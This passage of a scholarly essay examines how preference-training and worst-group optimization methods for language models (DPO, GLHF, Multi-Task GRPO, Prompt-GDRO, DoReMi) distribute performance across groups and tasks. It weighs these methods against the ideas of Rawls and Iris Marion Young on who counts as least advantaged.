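Each version is consistent with the choices people made, but each adds an assumption about how one person's rewards compare with another's. If we subtract the lowest reward, we assume that the worst available answer is equally bad for both types. If we also divide by the range, we assume that both types have the same amount at stake. If we use regret, we assume that the best available answer is equally good for both. That is doubtful if, for example, one type speaks a language in which the model writes poorly, because those users' regret is zero when they get the best available answer, even if that answer is bad.

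All three rules also depend on which answers are available. Under the regret rule, a model that must commit to one answer picks the short one, whose largest regret is 2, compared with 3 for the long one. Suppose a third answer is added, which type A values at 7 and type B at 0. The largest regrets become 6 for the short answer, 4 for the long one and 5 for the new one, so the model switches to the long answer. The theorem does not apply to these rules because they score an answer partly by the rewards of other answers, which is also why adding an answer can change the choice among the existing ones.

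### How well averaging serves different groups

Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, DPO, an ordinary preference training method, ranks answers by their Borda count rather than their average reward. An answer's Borda count here is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset. An and Du note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that preference training can implement this voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

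The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose one type of user values short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, another values them at 4, 1 and 0, and a third at 0, 1 and 0. If the types are equally common, short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO prefers medium ones, which nobody strongly favours. The result also depends on which alternatives the developer shows people. In another example in the paper, raising one answer's share of the dataset from 2 to 4 percent reverses the ranking of the other two.

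Better training can't fully solve this if the data are anonymous. If a fifth of users prefer one answer by 6 points and everyone else prefers the other by half a point, each answer wins about half of the comparisons, as it would if all users were indifferent between the two. The average reward differs between these two populations, but a developer who doesn't know which choices came from the same person can't tell them apart.

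Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), measure the damage. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. The idea comes from voting theory, where, according to *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced it in 2006. With utilities between 0 and 1, and one comparison from each user, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

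$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1},$$

where κ measures how reliably people's choices follow their preferences. This is 1.08 at κ = 1 and 2.07 at κ = 4. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a vote, reaches this limit with enough data. The distortion of ordinary RLHF can grow exponentially with κ.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to RLHF. It attributes the exponential growth in distortion to a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model tends to write. When the two match and training caps extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. In a plain-language summary, the researchers conclude that differences among users alone do not usually make RLHF fail.

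That conclusion concerns average utility, which can hide a badly served small group just as average loss can. If 5 percent of users have a utility of 0 and everyone else has 1, distortion is still at most 1.05. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore studies how RLHF's shortfall arises between individual participants and between groups, not only in total.

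*PEBS* (2026) starts with a shared reward model and adjusts it to each rater in PRISM, a dataset that links feedback to individual people. The adjustment reduced the loss on held-out comparisons by 5.7 percent on average, but the median change was close to zero. The shared model was adequate for most people but predicted poorly for a minority with unusual rating patterns, who accounted for the gain.

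### Guarantees for each group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion limit from the whole population to every group on a list. The groups may overlap, and the system must know each user's memberships. The paper's algorithm, GLHF, keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted combination of their mixtures, and each comparison updates all of that user's groups. This avoids training a separate model for every combination of memberships, which would be simpler but could require up to 1,024 models for ten groups.

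With enough data, GLHF reaches the same distortion limit in every listed group at once. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would under its own best fixed mixture. The guarantees are therefore better when group membership predicts people's preferences. As in multi-group learning, small groups get weaker guarantees. A group with 1 percent of the users has about ten times the statistical error of the whole population.

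Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home, plus a group containing everyone. In another test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion of the worst group, where lower is better.

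| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF for the whole population | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the worst-served group of coffee drinkers, a random coffee was better than either method that learned from the population as a whole. Those two methods raised average welfare above that of random choice but lowered it for several groups. This suggests that averaging can work tolerably for a population but not for its groups, though the study covered only four coffees and a chatbot can give a far wider range of answers. The researchers also chose the groups by judgment, partly from a sample they had set aside, and included groups whose tastes differed from the average. Groups that were less informative about taste might have led to smaller gains.

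They also criticize Group Robust Preference Optimization for comparing groups' losses with one another instead of with the lowest loss possible for each group. If the members of one group split evenly on every comparison, no model can bring that group's loss below 0.69. If the members of another agree 90 percent of the time, its loss can fall to 0.33. Worst-group training could keep concentrating on the divided group, which it can't help any further, and leave the other group's loss at 0.60.

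GLHF measures each group against its own best result, so it works without establishing whether a utility of 0.6 for one group is worth more than 0.5 for another. It still averages utilities within each group, which assumes that the members' utilities share a common unit.

### Personalization

GLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization can both give different groups different answers, which removes much of the conflict between groups. If half of users like only one answer and the other half like only another, any fixed mixture of the two has an average utility of 0.5, while a model given the user's group can achieve 1.

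Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, adapt Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which "group" means several answers to one prompt. GRPO normally scores an answer relative to the others in its group. The personalized version instead uses

$$\frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p},$$

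where R is the answer's reward, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of past rewards for the user's cluster p. A reward of 0.5 is then a good result in a cluster that usually gets 0.3 and a poor one in a cluster that usually gets 0.8. This is another rescaling of the kind used to defend max-min, and it assumes that one standard deviation means the same in every cluster.

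On a film recommendation task with four options, accuracy rose from 63.8 to 65.8 percent. Ten clusters of users worked better than one. The developers formed these clusters from users' profiles. For book reviews they had no profiles and used the star rating instead, so someone who loved one book and hated another would count as two different types of user.

Personalization can go further and treat each person separately, as *PEBS* does, so that nobody has to belong to a cluster large enough to be detected. But a person who has given little feedback reveals little about their preferences. To handle this, *PEBS* pulls each rater's adjustment towards the population's, so an unusual person with few ratings is treated much like everyone else. Shirali and colleagues add that training individual reward models takes a lot of computation and storage.

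They also point out that a single model for everyone is sometimes necessary, because the system can't tell what type of user is asking. It can also be preferable, because a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Two people who disagree about whether a vaccine is safe should not get different answers about it. And when a committee asks for one summary that all its members will read, the model still has to choose between a short one and a long one.

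## Groups of tasks and prompts in language model training

Developers can also group training data by type of task, so that the worst-off group is a task instead of a group of people. Two systems from 2026 do this for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions and logic puzzles. Multi-Task GRPO uses a list of tasks that the developer supplies, while Prompt-GDRO sorts prompts by how often the model has recently solved them. Neither system's groups are based on who would use the model or for what.

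### Multi-Task GRPO

Both systems build on GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the answers with above-average reward more likely. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-Task GRPO* that when developers use GRPO on several tasks at once, some tasks improve while others stagnate. They start from the group DRO objective and replace each group's loss with the model's average reward on each task. Three of the researchers had also worked on Group Robust Preference Optimization, the method for labelled groups of users.

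Setting the weights by loss, as group DRO does, doesn't work with GRPO. If the answers to a prompt are all wrong or all right, none is better than average, so the loss is about zero. A task the model always fails can therefore have about the same loss as one it always gets right, so Ramesh and colleagues update the weights from the rewards instead.

The strict max-min rule also had problems in a test with three kinds of puzzle. It gave nearly all the weight to whichever task was currently worst until another task fell behind it. One task got almost no weight after the early steps, and both worst-task and average accuracy were low.

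As a remedy, the researchers score each task by

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the model's average reward on task k, $I_k$ is the latest change in the GRPO objective on that task, and λ is a setting. Tasks with a score below the weighted average gain weight. Suppose λ is 0.2 and two equally weighted tasks have rewards of 0.3 and 0.5. If neither is improving, their scores are 0.06 and 0.10, and the weaker task gains weight. If the weaker task has just improved by 0.05, its score is 0.11, and the stronger task gains weight instead. A larger λ brings the method closer to the strict rule.

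They also tried simply pulling the weights back towards equality. With three tasks, this did about as well on the worst task, but with nine tasks the same setting did worse than DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards prompts whose answers all get the same reward.

Discarding uninformative prompts creates an imbalance between tasks, because some tasks have many more of them. Changing only the task weights gave one task an average weight of about 0.80 but only about 45 percent of the usable prompts. Multi-Task GRPO therefore keeps drawing prompts until each task has its intended share of usable ones, or until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. If three-quarters of a task's prompts are usually uninformative, it draws four times as many at the start.

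The puzzles were Countdown (combining numbers to reach a target), Zebra (working out from clues who has what) and ARC (inferring a rule from examples). The nine-task test used easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle. The last test combined ARC with mathematics and science questions. The table shows percent accuracy on the worst task.

| Test | GRPO | DAPO | Multi-Task GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
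| Three puzzles, 3-billion-parameter model | 30.3 | 52.6 | 58.8 |
| Nine puzzles, 3-billion-parameter model | about 30 | about 40 | 46.3 |
| Puzzles, mathematics and science, 7-billion-parameter model | 15.0 | 25.0 | 37.6 |

Multi-Task GRPO beat GRPO by 16 to 28 points. It beat DAPO by about 6 points on the puzzles and 12.6 in the last test. The lead of about 6 points is less certain because the puzzle accuracies come from 200 test problems per task, so each has a margin of error of about 7 points.

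The new sampling procedure produced most of the 28-point gain without favouring the weakest task. With equal weights for all three puzzles, it reached 54.6 percent worst-task accuracy, and adaptive weights added only 4.2 points. Adaptive weights without the new sampling reached 41.9 percent and lowered average accuracy from 52.0 to 43.9 percent.

### Prompt-GDRO

Prompt-GDRO, the system in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, groups prompts by pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight answers is correct, so it needs no list of tasks. It estimates pass@8 from the model's recent attempts at each prompt and places the prompt in one of ten bins, from 0–10 percent up to 90–100 percent. A prompt changes bins as the model improves, but only after its estimate crosses a boundary by a set margin, so that chance results don't move it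 back and forth.

An adversary keeps a running average of the GRPO loss in each bin and gives bins with higher losses exponentially higher weights. Each bin's weight, capped at 15, multiplies the effect of its prompts on the model. An adjustment for bin size keeps common bins from dominating.

The researchers trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and compared each run's best checkpoint. The table gives pass@8 in percent.

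| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 4.9 | 9.7% |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 7.4 | 13.1% |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 5.6 | 9.0% |

These gains are in overall performance and don't show what happened to the worst bin. The closest evidence is a small study on the MATH benchmark, where accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9 percent with GRPO to 39.6 percent. A companion method, Rollout-GDRO, produced similar overall gains without giving any group more weight. It varies the number of answers per prompt between 2 and 12, with an average of 4.

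### The learnable frontier

The paper numbers its bins inconsistently. It defines bin 0 as the prompts that the model almost never solves, but the caption of its opening figure describes bin 0 as "solved tasks". The definition fits the results better. At the end of training, about 45 percent of the smallest model's prompts were still in bin 0, while the largest model had almost none there. If bin 0 held the solved prompts, we would expect the largest model to have more prompts there than the smallest.

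The same figure shows the adversary's extra weight going to bins 6 to 8, which the paper calls the reasoning frontier. These bins are defined as the prompts that the model solves within eight attempts 60 to 90 percent of the time. If attempts are independent, each answer has an 11 to 25 percent chance of being right. These prompts are hard, but those in bin 0 are much harder, with at most a 1.3 percent chance per answer.

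The frontier is therefore not the worst-served group by success rate. Early in training, prompts that were easier than average for the model clearly received more weight. This tendency faded, and for the largest model it eventually reversed slightly, when most prompts were in the high bins and the adversary kept some weight on the remaining failures.

The behaviour of GRPO probably explains much of this. Prompt-GDRO's adversary follows the GRPO loss, which Ramesh and colleagues avoided using to set weights because it can be the same for total failure and total success. Even the maximum weight would do little for bin 0, because training needs a mixture of right and wrong answers to learn from a prompt. With four answers per prompt, at most about 5 percent of the prompts in bin 0 would get such a mixture, compared with between 37 and 68 percent in bins 6 to 8. Concentrating on the frontier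 is a sensible use of limited computing power, but it gives the least help to the prompts on which the model fails most.

### Earlier work on pretraining data

A high loss does not always mean that a model can improve, and researchers had already encountered this problem in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) used software to sort sentences into topics and trained on the worst mixture of topics. With ordinary losses, training focused almost entirely on hard topics such as long news stories, even when the model could not improve on them. They therefore subtracted an estimate of the lowest possible loss for each topic from that topic's loss. On restaurant and business reviews, which made up a tenth of the training data, their method's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.5 points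 lower than that of average-loss training.

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to 22 domains, such as Wikipedia, computer code and scientific papers. They trained a small reference model, then used group DRO on another small model to find the domains where its loss was furthest above the reference model's. The resulting domain weights determined the data mixture for a model about 30 times larger. Average accuracy on later tests rose by 6.5 points.

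Predictions improved on all 22 domains, including those whose weights were reduced. Web text rose from 11 to 61 percent of the mixture, while papers from arXiv fell from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. Learning from one kind of text evidently helped with others.

Later work has largely moved away from the worst-domain objective. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that *DoReMi*'s weights fluctuate strongly during training and take a lot of computation to learn. It also reports that most methods now predict validation loss from the mixture and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The method in *Olmix* (2026), which its developers used for the language model Olmo 3, minimizes the average loss over a set of tasks.

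The choice of domains still matters under these objectives. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* that reweighting whole domains assumes the data have a useful partition. Most methods divide data by source, but *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment in which dividing it by topic gave better results with the same method and training budget. In *Organize the Web* (2025), web pages were divided by topic, by format or into automatic clusters. All three divisions helped, and format gave the best balance between the two target tests. *R&B* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2025) regroups the data by meaning before balancing it. All this work judges a partition by whether it improves the model, without having to argue that a domain deserves protection.

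### What the task list decides

Multi-Task GRPO leaves the partition to whoever writes the task list. Suppose two models have the following accuracies, in percent, on three tasks with equal numbers of prompts:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 80 | 70 |
| Arithmetic | 90 | 64 |
| Logic | 30 | 50 |

The next table shows how the list affects their scores.

| Task list | Worst task, A | Worst task, B | Average of tasks, A | Average of tasks, B |
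|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate tasks | 30 | 50 | 66.7 | 61.3 |
| Logic listed twice | 30 | 50 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Arithmetic and logic merged | 60 | 57 | 70.0 | 63.5 |

Listing logic twice leaves both worst-task scores unchanged, because the minimum of a list doesn't depend on how often a number appears. But the repetition changes the averages enough to make model B the winner. A worst-task objective therefore offers some protection against a list that contains five versions of the same benchmark. In practice, the protection is incomplete, because Multi-Task GRPO starts with equal weights, so a task listed twice starts with twice the weight of a task listed once.

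Merging tasks is more dangerous. Combining arithmetic and logic into a single "reasoning" task gives model A the better worst-task score, even though it still fails 70 percent of the logic problems. The scores also depend on the mix of prompts within the merged task. With nine arithmetic problems for every logic problem, model A would score 84 percent on reasoning, and summarizing would become its weakest task.

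Splitting can reveal such failures. In the nine-task test, the hard Zebra puzzles were the worst task, and grouping all Zebra puzzles into one task would have averaged them with the easy ones. But whoever splits a task also decides how hard its hardest part is. For example, the difficulty of an ARC problem depends on the length of its strings, so a developer could create a new worst task by making the strings longer.

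If a task were unsolvable, its reward and improvement would both stay near zero, so Multi-Task GRPO would keep raising its weight and the sampler would waste time searching for usable prompts. *DoReMi* handles this case better because it uses excess loss relative to a reference model, which would also do badly on the task. Nothing in the objective protects tasks outside the training mixture, and Ramesh and colleagues leave robustness on those tasks to future work.

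### Whether a task can be disadvantaged

A task has no interests of its own, so any moral reason to improve performance on it must come from the people who depend on it. Nearly everyone who needs translation from a particular minority language may belong to one community, and neglecting that task then means neglecting the community. But hardly anyone depends on a language model to solve Countdown or Zebra puzzles. Developers train on them to build general skills, so a moral case for giving them extra weight would need evidence that those skills help people with other tasks.

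Equal concern for tasks can also worsen results for every user. Suppose a service has two kinds of user. Puzzle fans send 20 percent puzzles and 80 percent translation requests, while newcomers to a country send half translation requests and half requests for help with official letters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 40 | 60 |
| Official letters | 70 | 60 |
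| Translation | 70 | 60 |
| Puzzle fans, over all their requests | 64 | 60 |
| Newcomers, over all their requests | 70 | 60 |

Model D has the better worst-task score and treats all three tasks equally, but both kinds of user get more correct answers from model C. The result would change if some people used the service only for puzzles, since they would get 40 percent accuracy from model C and 60 percent from model D. A developer needs data on how people combine tasks to know whether the worst task identifies a badly served group, and neither of the 2026 systems uses such data.

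Balanced performance across tasks can also hide unequal performance within a task, for example when a model handles official letters much better in one language than in another.

### Balanced competence as a product goal

An engineer can reply that none of this requires a moral claim. Ramesh and colleagues argue that a model that excels at competition mathematics but struggles with basic logic is unreliable as a general-purpose reasoner. A company may choose its task list to avoid selling a product with serious weak spots.

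Worst-task accuracy is useful for this purpose because it sets a floor on overall accuracy for any mixture of the listed tasks, as long as performance on each task stays the same. In the earlier example, the floor is 30 percent for model A and 50 percent for model B. But if customers divide the rest of their requests equally between summarizing and arithmetic, model B has the higher overall accuracy only when logic makes up more than about 47 percent of requests. A company that expects far less logic than that would be giving up a lot of overall accuracy for the higher floor.

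The case for balance is stronger when a job requires several skills in a row. If a job needs one summary, one calculation and one logical inference, and errors are independent, model A completes it 21.6 percent of the time and model B 22.4 percent, despite model B's lower average. But if the job needs only the summary and the calculation, model A completes it 72 percent of the time and model B 45 percent.

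## Whether the group with the highest loss is the one worst off

A company can want its model to have a high minimum level of performance without making a moral claim, but researchers who train for the worst-off group of people usually do make one. They often cite John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged, meaning the people whose place in society gives them the poorest prospects in life. Worst-group training focuses on the people for whom one model has the highest loss, who may not be the same people.

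### Rawls's least advantaged

Rawls allowed social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged and attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach. The first condition, called the difference principle, ranks below equal basic liberties, so a rise in poor people's incomes could not justify taking away their vote.

Rawls's principle compares people by their primary goods, things anyone would want whatever their aims, such as opportunities, income and wealth. It compares social positions rather than named individuals. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) points out that Rawls illustrated the principle with the average expectations of social classes and of a "representative man" in the worst-off class.

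Rawls admitted that defining the worst-off class was a serious difficulty and that some arbitrariness was unavoidable. He suggested either picking a position, such as unskilled worker, and including everyone with about that income or less, or including everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. So even in the original theory, someone has to decide who belongs to the group.

*Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) stresses that the least advantaged group includes more than the very worst-off individuals, and that Rawls gave priority to the group's total or average benefit. Suppose the group has three members, and one policy gives them 1, 4 and 4 units while another gives them 2 each. The equal policy is better under a rule that considers only the single worst-off person, but the unequal one is better under Rawls's rule because the group gets 9 units in total instead of 6. Group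 DRO resembles Rawls's rule here because it uses the mean loss of a labelled group. CVaR with a tiny α is closer to the first rule.

The difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, which an essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) says includes the constitution, the courts, property law, the economy and the family. Rawls did not intend the principle for small decisions, and did not think max-min was a good rule for uncertain choices in general. He thought it suited people choosing the basic structure without knowing their own place in it, because they would not know the probabilities, would gain little from having more than the guaranteed minimum, and could face terrible outcomes below it. A developer, however, usually has some idea of how common each group is and can soon replace a bad model.

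### From social positions to subsets of data

Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, give the fullest defence of applying Rawls's ideas to machine learning. They note that earlier papers on fairness without group labels, including those by Hashimoto, Lahoti, Martinez and their colleagues, invoke Rawls but don't explain how their methods follow from his theory. Their own explanation starts from the veil of ignorance, Rawls's device of having people choose principles without knowing who they will be. People choosing this way would want a model that serves no subgroup badly, whether or not that subgroup has been listed in advance.

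They add that lists of protected characteristics do nothing for people whose vulnerability is unrecorded or not yet known, such as those with certain disabilities or unusual mental traits. This is a strong reason for looking beyond a list. But the resulting rule differs from Rawls's in almost every part:

| | Difference principle | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | Typical members of social positions | Any subset the method can form |
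| Measure | Primary goods over a lifetime | Loss on one task |
| Object of choice | The main institutions of society | One model |

Barsotti and Koçer also define a fair model as one that doesn't make more systematic errors for any subgroup than for others. Minimizing the largest error doesn't guarantee this equality. A model with error rates of 5 and 9 percent for two groups has a lower maximum than a model with 10 percent for both, but it doesn't meet the definition.

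Applying max-min to single models rather than institutions raises a further problem, because choices that each look fair can together leave every group worse off. Suppose two services each choose between an equal design, which gives groups A and B 4 points each, and an unequal one. The unequal design gives A 3 points and B 10 in the first service, and the reverse in the second. Max-min picks the equal design both times, so each group gets 8 points in total, while the unequal designs would have given each group 13. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) likewise argues that applying the principle locally isn't enough to make a society fair.

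Defining the least advantaged group for an algorithm is also harder than it looks. Consider a mutual insurance company, owned by its 1,000 customers, that uses a model to decide on claims. Fifty customers each lose $1,000, and the model wrongly rejects five of their claims. To pay the other 45, the company charges every customer a $45 premium. The five rejected customers end the year down $1,045, which is $45 more than they would have lost without insurance. If they count as the least advantaged group, max-min requires the company to close.

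By CVaR, the worst-off 0.5 percent of customers lose $1,045 on average with insurance and $1,000 without it. The worst-off 5 percent lose $145 with it and $1,000 without it. Abolishing insurance to help the five rejected customers seems absurd, because nobody could have known beforehand who they would be, and everybody faced a much smaller risk of a large loss with insurance. A method that forms its subset after seeing the outcomes allows this result, but Rawls's social positions avoid it because people occupy them before the outcomes are known.

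### What loss leaves out

Even a sensibly chosen group may have a high loss only because its outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose a bank forecasts customers' incomes for the next month to warn them about overdrafts. Low-paid staff on fixed salaries earn nearly the same every month, while property developers may earn nothing in March and a large sum in April. Worst-group training would give the developers extra weight. For a similar reason, men are the worst-served sex in the Adult census data when loss is measured by accuracy.

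Developers can reduce this problem by subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss that any model could achieve for that group, as several methods in multi-group learning and pretraining do. That doesn't help when the labels are wrong. Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, distinguish the recorded outcome, such as an arrest, from the fact that would justify treating someone differently, such as guilt. A model can predict arrests very well in a neighbourhood where the police often arrest innocent people.

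The same can happen in medicine. Suppose a model that recommends patients for specialist care is trained on doctors' past referrals. Two clinics each have 100 patients, 40 of whom need a specialist. Clinic A refers all 40, but clinic B has few appointments to offer and refers only five.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a specialist | 40 | 40 |
| Patients whom doctors referred | 40 | 5 |
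| Patients whom the model recommends | 40 | 0 |
| Model's errors, judged by referrals | 20 | 5 |
| Model's errors, judged by need | 20 | 40 |

In clinic A, the model misses ten patients who need a specialist and recommends ten who don't. In clinic B it recommends nobody, which agrees with the records for 95 patients. Worst-group training would therefore concentrate on clinic A, even though both the doctors and the model serve clinic B's patients worse. Naming the right groups in advance would not change this, because the developer would still be comparing the clinics by how well the model matches their records rather than how well it serves their patients.

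Loss can also mislead when every label is correct, since the same mistake costs some people more than others. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, would have developers measure the benefit or harm that each decision brings to the person concerned. A loan is worth much more to someone who can repay it than to someone who can't. Their measure counts only what people gain or lose through the decisions, however, and leaves out how well off they were beforehand. With three groups, error, harm and overall position can each point to a different one:

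| Group | Error rate | Harm per error | Mean harm | Resources before | Resources after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 5 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| Q | 10% | 40 | 4 | 80 | 76 |
| R | 5% | 40 | 2 | 30 | 28 |

Suppose a model makes the most errors on group P, group Q suffers the most harm from the model, and group R is the least advantaged in roughly Rawls's sense. A developer who minimizes worst-group loss will help P.

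Defenders can reply that an error is a burden whoever bears it. A rich patient with a missed tumour is badly off in a way that a tumour detector can address, and the detector's developer can't redistribute wealth. Many egalitarian philosophers would also say it's unfair for one person to fare worse than another through no choice of their own, whatever groups the two belong to.

I find this reply convincing when the labels are reliable and a mistake harms everyone about equally, as it roughly does in tumour detection.

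 It supports helping badly served people wherever they are, but it doesn't make them the least advantaged members of society.

### Young's reason for comparing social groups

In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished social groups from aggregates. An aggregate is a more or less arbitrary collection of people whom an outsider groups by some attribute, as an insurance company does with smokers. Members of a social group have particular relations to one another and to everyone else. In what Young called a structural group, such as a class, race or gender, those relations affect people's opportunities throughout their lives.

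Young borrowed an image from Marilyn Frye to explain how. A single wire can't stop a bird from flying, so someone who examines a birdcage one wire at a time won't understand why the bird stays inside. Young's example is racial segregation in American cities. Discrimination limits where people can live, landlords let buildings decay, investors and employers leave, and politicians neglect the schools. Each step makes the others worse, even if nobody intends the result.

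Some arithmetic shows why this matters for algorithms. Suppose people rely on ten automated services, each of which fails 10 percent of its users. If the failures are independent, about 0.16 percent of people experience five or more failures. Now suppose each service still fails 10 percent of its users, but all of them speak one dialect, whose speakers make up a fifth of the population. Each service then fails half of those speakers, and 62 percent of them experience five or more failures.

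If each service infers its own badly served subset, the developers may never notice that these subsets contain the same people. Comparing the same social groups across services would reveal the overlap. Overlap would also change the earlier example of two services, where the unequal designs worked out well only because A lost in one and B in the other. If B had received 10 points and A 3 both times, A would have ended up with 6, less than the 8 it got from the equal designs.

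Hertweck, Heitz and Loi give social groups a similar role. They argue that a theory of justice describes an ideal distribution among individuals, and that every real system departs from it. They say developers should check how large the departures are for individuals and whether these fall unfairly on some groups. They also warn against treating a good result as proof of justice, because the statistics leave out power and the wider social setting.

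Young's argument is a good reason to measure results for socially salient groups. It is a weaker reason to use those groups in training, because Alloula and colleagues found that training with the two groups that had unequal accuracy didn't help the group with lower accuracy. A developer could compare a model's results by race and sex but use different groups to train it.

### Changing groups and fixed categories

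A list of salient groups can go out of date. According to Young, before the British began to conquer New Zealand, its inhabitants saw themselves as belonging to dozens or hundreds of groups, and nobody thought of them all as Maori. They came to seem alike only in comparison with the English. Since relations between people create social groups, new relations can create new groups, and a list that suits one country may miss important divisions in another. Barsotti and Koçer's concern for people whose vulnerability isn't yet known applies most strongly here.

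Young also opposed defining a group by attributes that all its members must share. Such definitions draw rigid boundaries where relations are fluid, exclude people who identify with the group, and tend to treat some members' experience as normal while marginalizing others. Recording race in a single column of a dataset can lead to the same mistakes.

*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) quotes a related objection from Hanna and colleagues, who argue that making racial categories mathematically comparable denies the hierarchy between them. Worst-group training is open to this objection even when it uses racial labels. If white and Black users have the same error rate, the training gives them the same priority, whatever other disadvantages either group faces.

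Some critics go further and worry that fixed categories entrench the divisions they describe. This could happen if, for example, officials began sorting people by the categories a model needed. But Hanna and colleagues' objection doesn't show that it does, and a developer who stops recording race can no longer find out whether a model serves one race badly.

*Social groups and normative individualism* describes a tension behind these disputes. We need groups to explain structural injustice, but it seems odd to say that a group suffers over and above its members. Young avoided this tension by denying that a group exists apart from its members and their relations. On that view, a developer can use group comparisons as evidence of how people are being treated without assuming that a category is owed low loss.

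### Why some groups have to be ruled out

Someone could try to avoid choosing by demanding fairness to every possible group. Cangiotti and Loi prove that this is impossible for almost any procedure that makes mistakes. Their example is a criminal court. Write J = 1 if a defendant is innocent and J = 0 if the defendant is guilty. The court is fair to two groups if equally innocent or equally guilty people have the same chance of conviction in both:

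$$P(\text{convicted} \mid J=j,\, G_1) = P(\text{convicted} \mid J=j,\, G_2) \quad \text{for } j = 0 \text{ and } j = 1.$$

A group is morally arbitrary, on their definition, if it rests on anything other than guilt or innocence. The proof then has three steps:

1. If the court is deterministic, some set of facts about each case settles the verdict. Let X = 1 when the facts lead to acquittal and X = 0 when they lead to conviction.
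2. If the court makes some mistakes, there are innocent people with different values of X, or guilty people with different values, or both. (This leaves aside courts that give everyone the same verdict and a perverse court that convicts exactly the innocent.)
3. Take the people with X = 1 as one group and those with X = 0 as the other. Among equally innocent or equally guilty people, the chance of conviction is 0 in one group and 1 in the other.

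Suppose a court wrongly convicts ten of 100 innocent defendants because they sounded nervous. The conviction rate is then 100 percent among innocent people who sounded nervous and zero among the other innocent people. One might object that sounding nervous isn't an arbitrary trait, since a reasonable court's evidence tends to track guilt. Cangiotti and Loi answer that a defendant's sex could also correlate with guilt, and most people would still find it unfair to convict on that basis.

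The proof does not apply to a lottery, because tossing a coin gives every innocent defendant the same chance of acquittal. But guilty defendants get that chance too. Cangiotti and Loi conclude that we should either give up on group fairness or find a better theory of which groups matter, and they favour the latter.

Max-min over every possible group fails for the same reason Kearns and colleagues gave for not auditing every subset. Every imperfect deterministic model has a group it always gets wrong, so all such models do equally badly on their worst group. A minimum group size or a limited adversary breaks this tie, but neither was designed to identify the groups that matter morally.

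Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues propose that developers compare only relevant groups, meaning those where membership is a plausible cause, direct or indirect, of unequal outcomes or predictions. Race can define relevant groups in a racist society, and gender can in a sexist one. The weekday someone was born normally doesn't, even if the error rate happens to be higher for people born on one weekday.

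This rules out many accidental groups but still allows many others. Every input a model uses is a cause of its predictions, so people with short credit histories would qualify, as would people who moved house twice last year. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues also ask which features entitle people to equal consideration, and the answer decides most of the remaining cases. People refused a loan because of a short credit history have no complaint if that is a fair reason to refuse them. But they may have one if their histories are short because they recently immigrated, and causal analysis alone won't settle whether they do.

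### Large gaps above a higher floor

Some critics accept the choice of groups but object to max-min itself, because it depends only on the lowest level of performance. Suppose one speech recognizer is 80 percent accurate for both young and old speakers, and another is 98 percent accurate for the young and 81 percent for the old. The second ranks higher under max-min, despite the 17-point gap between the groups.

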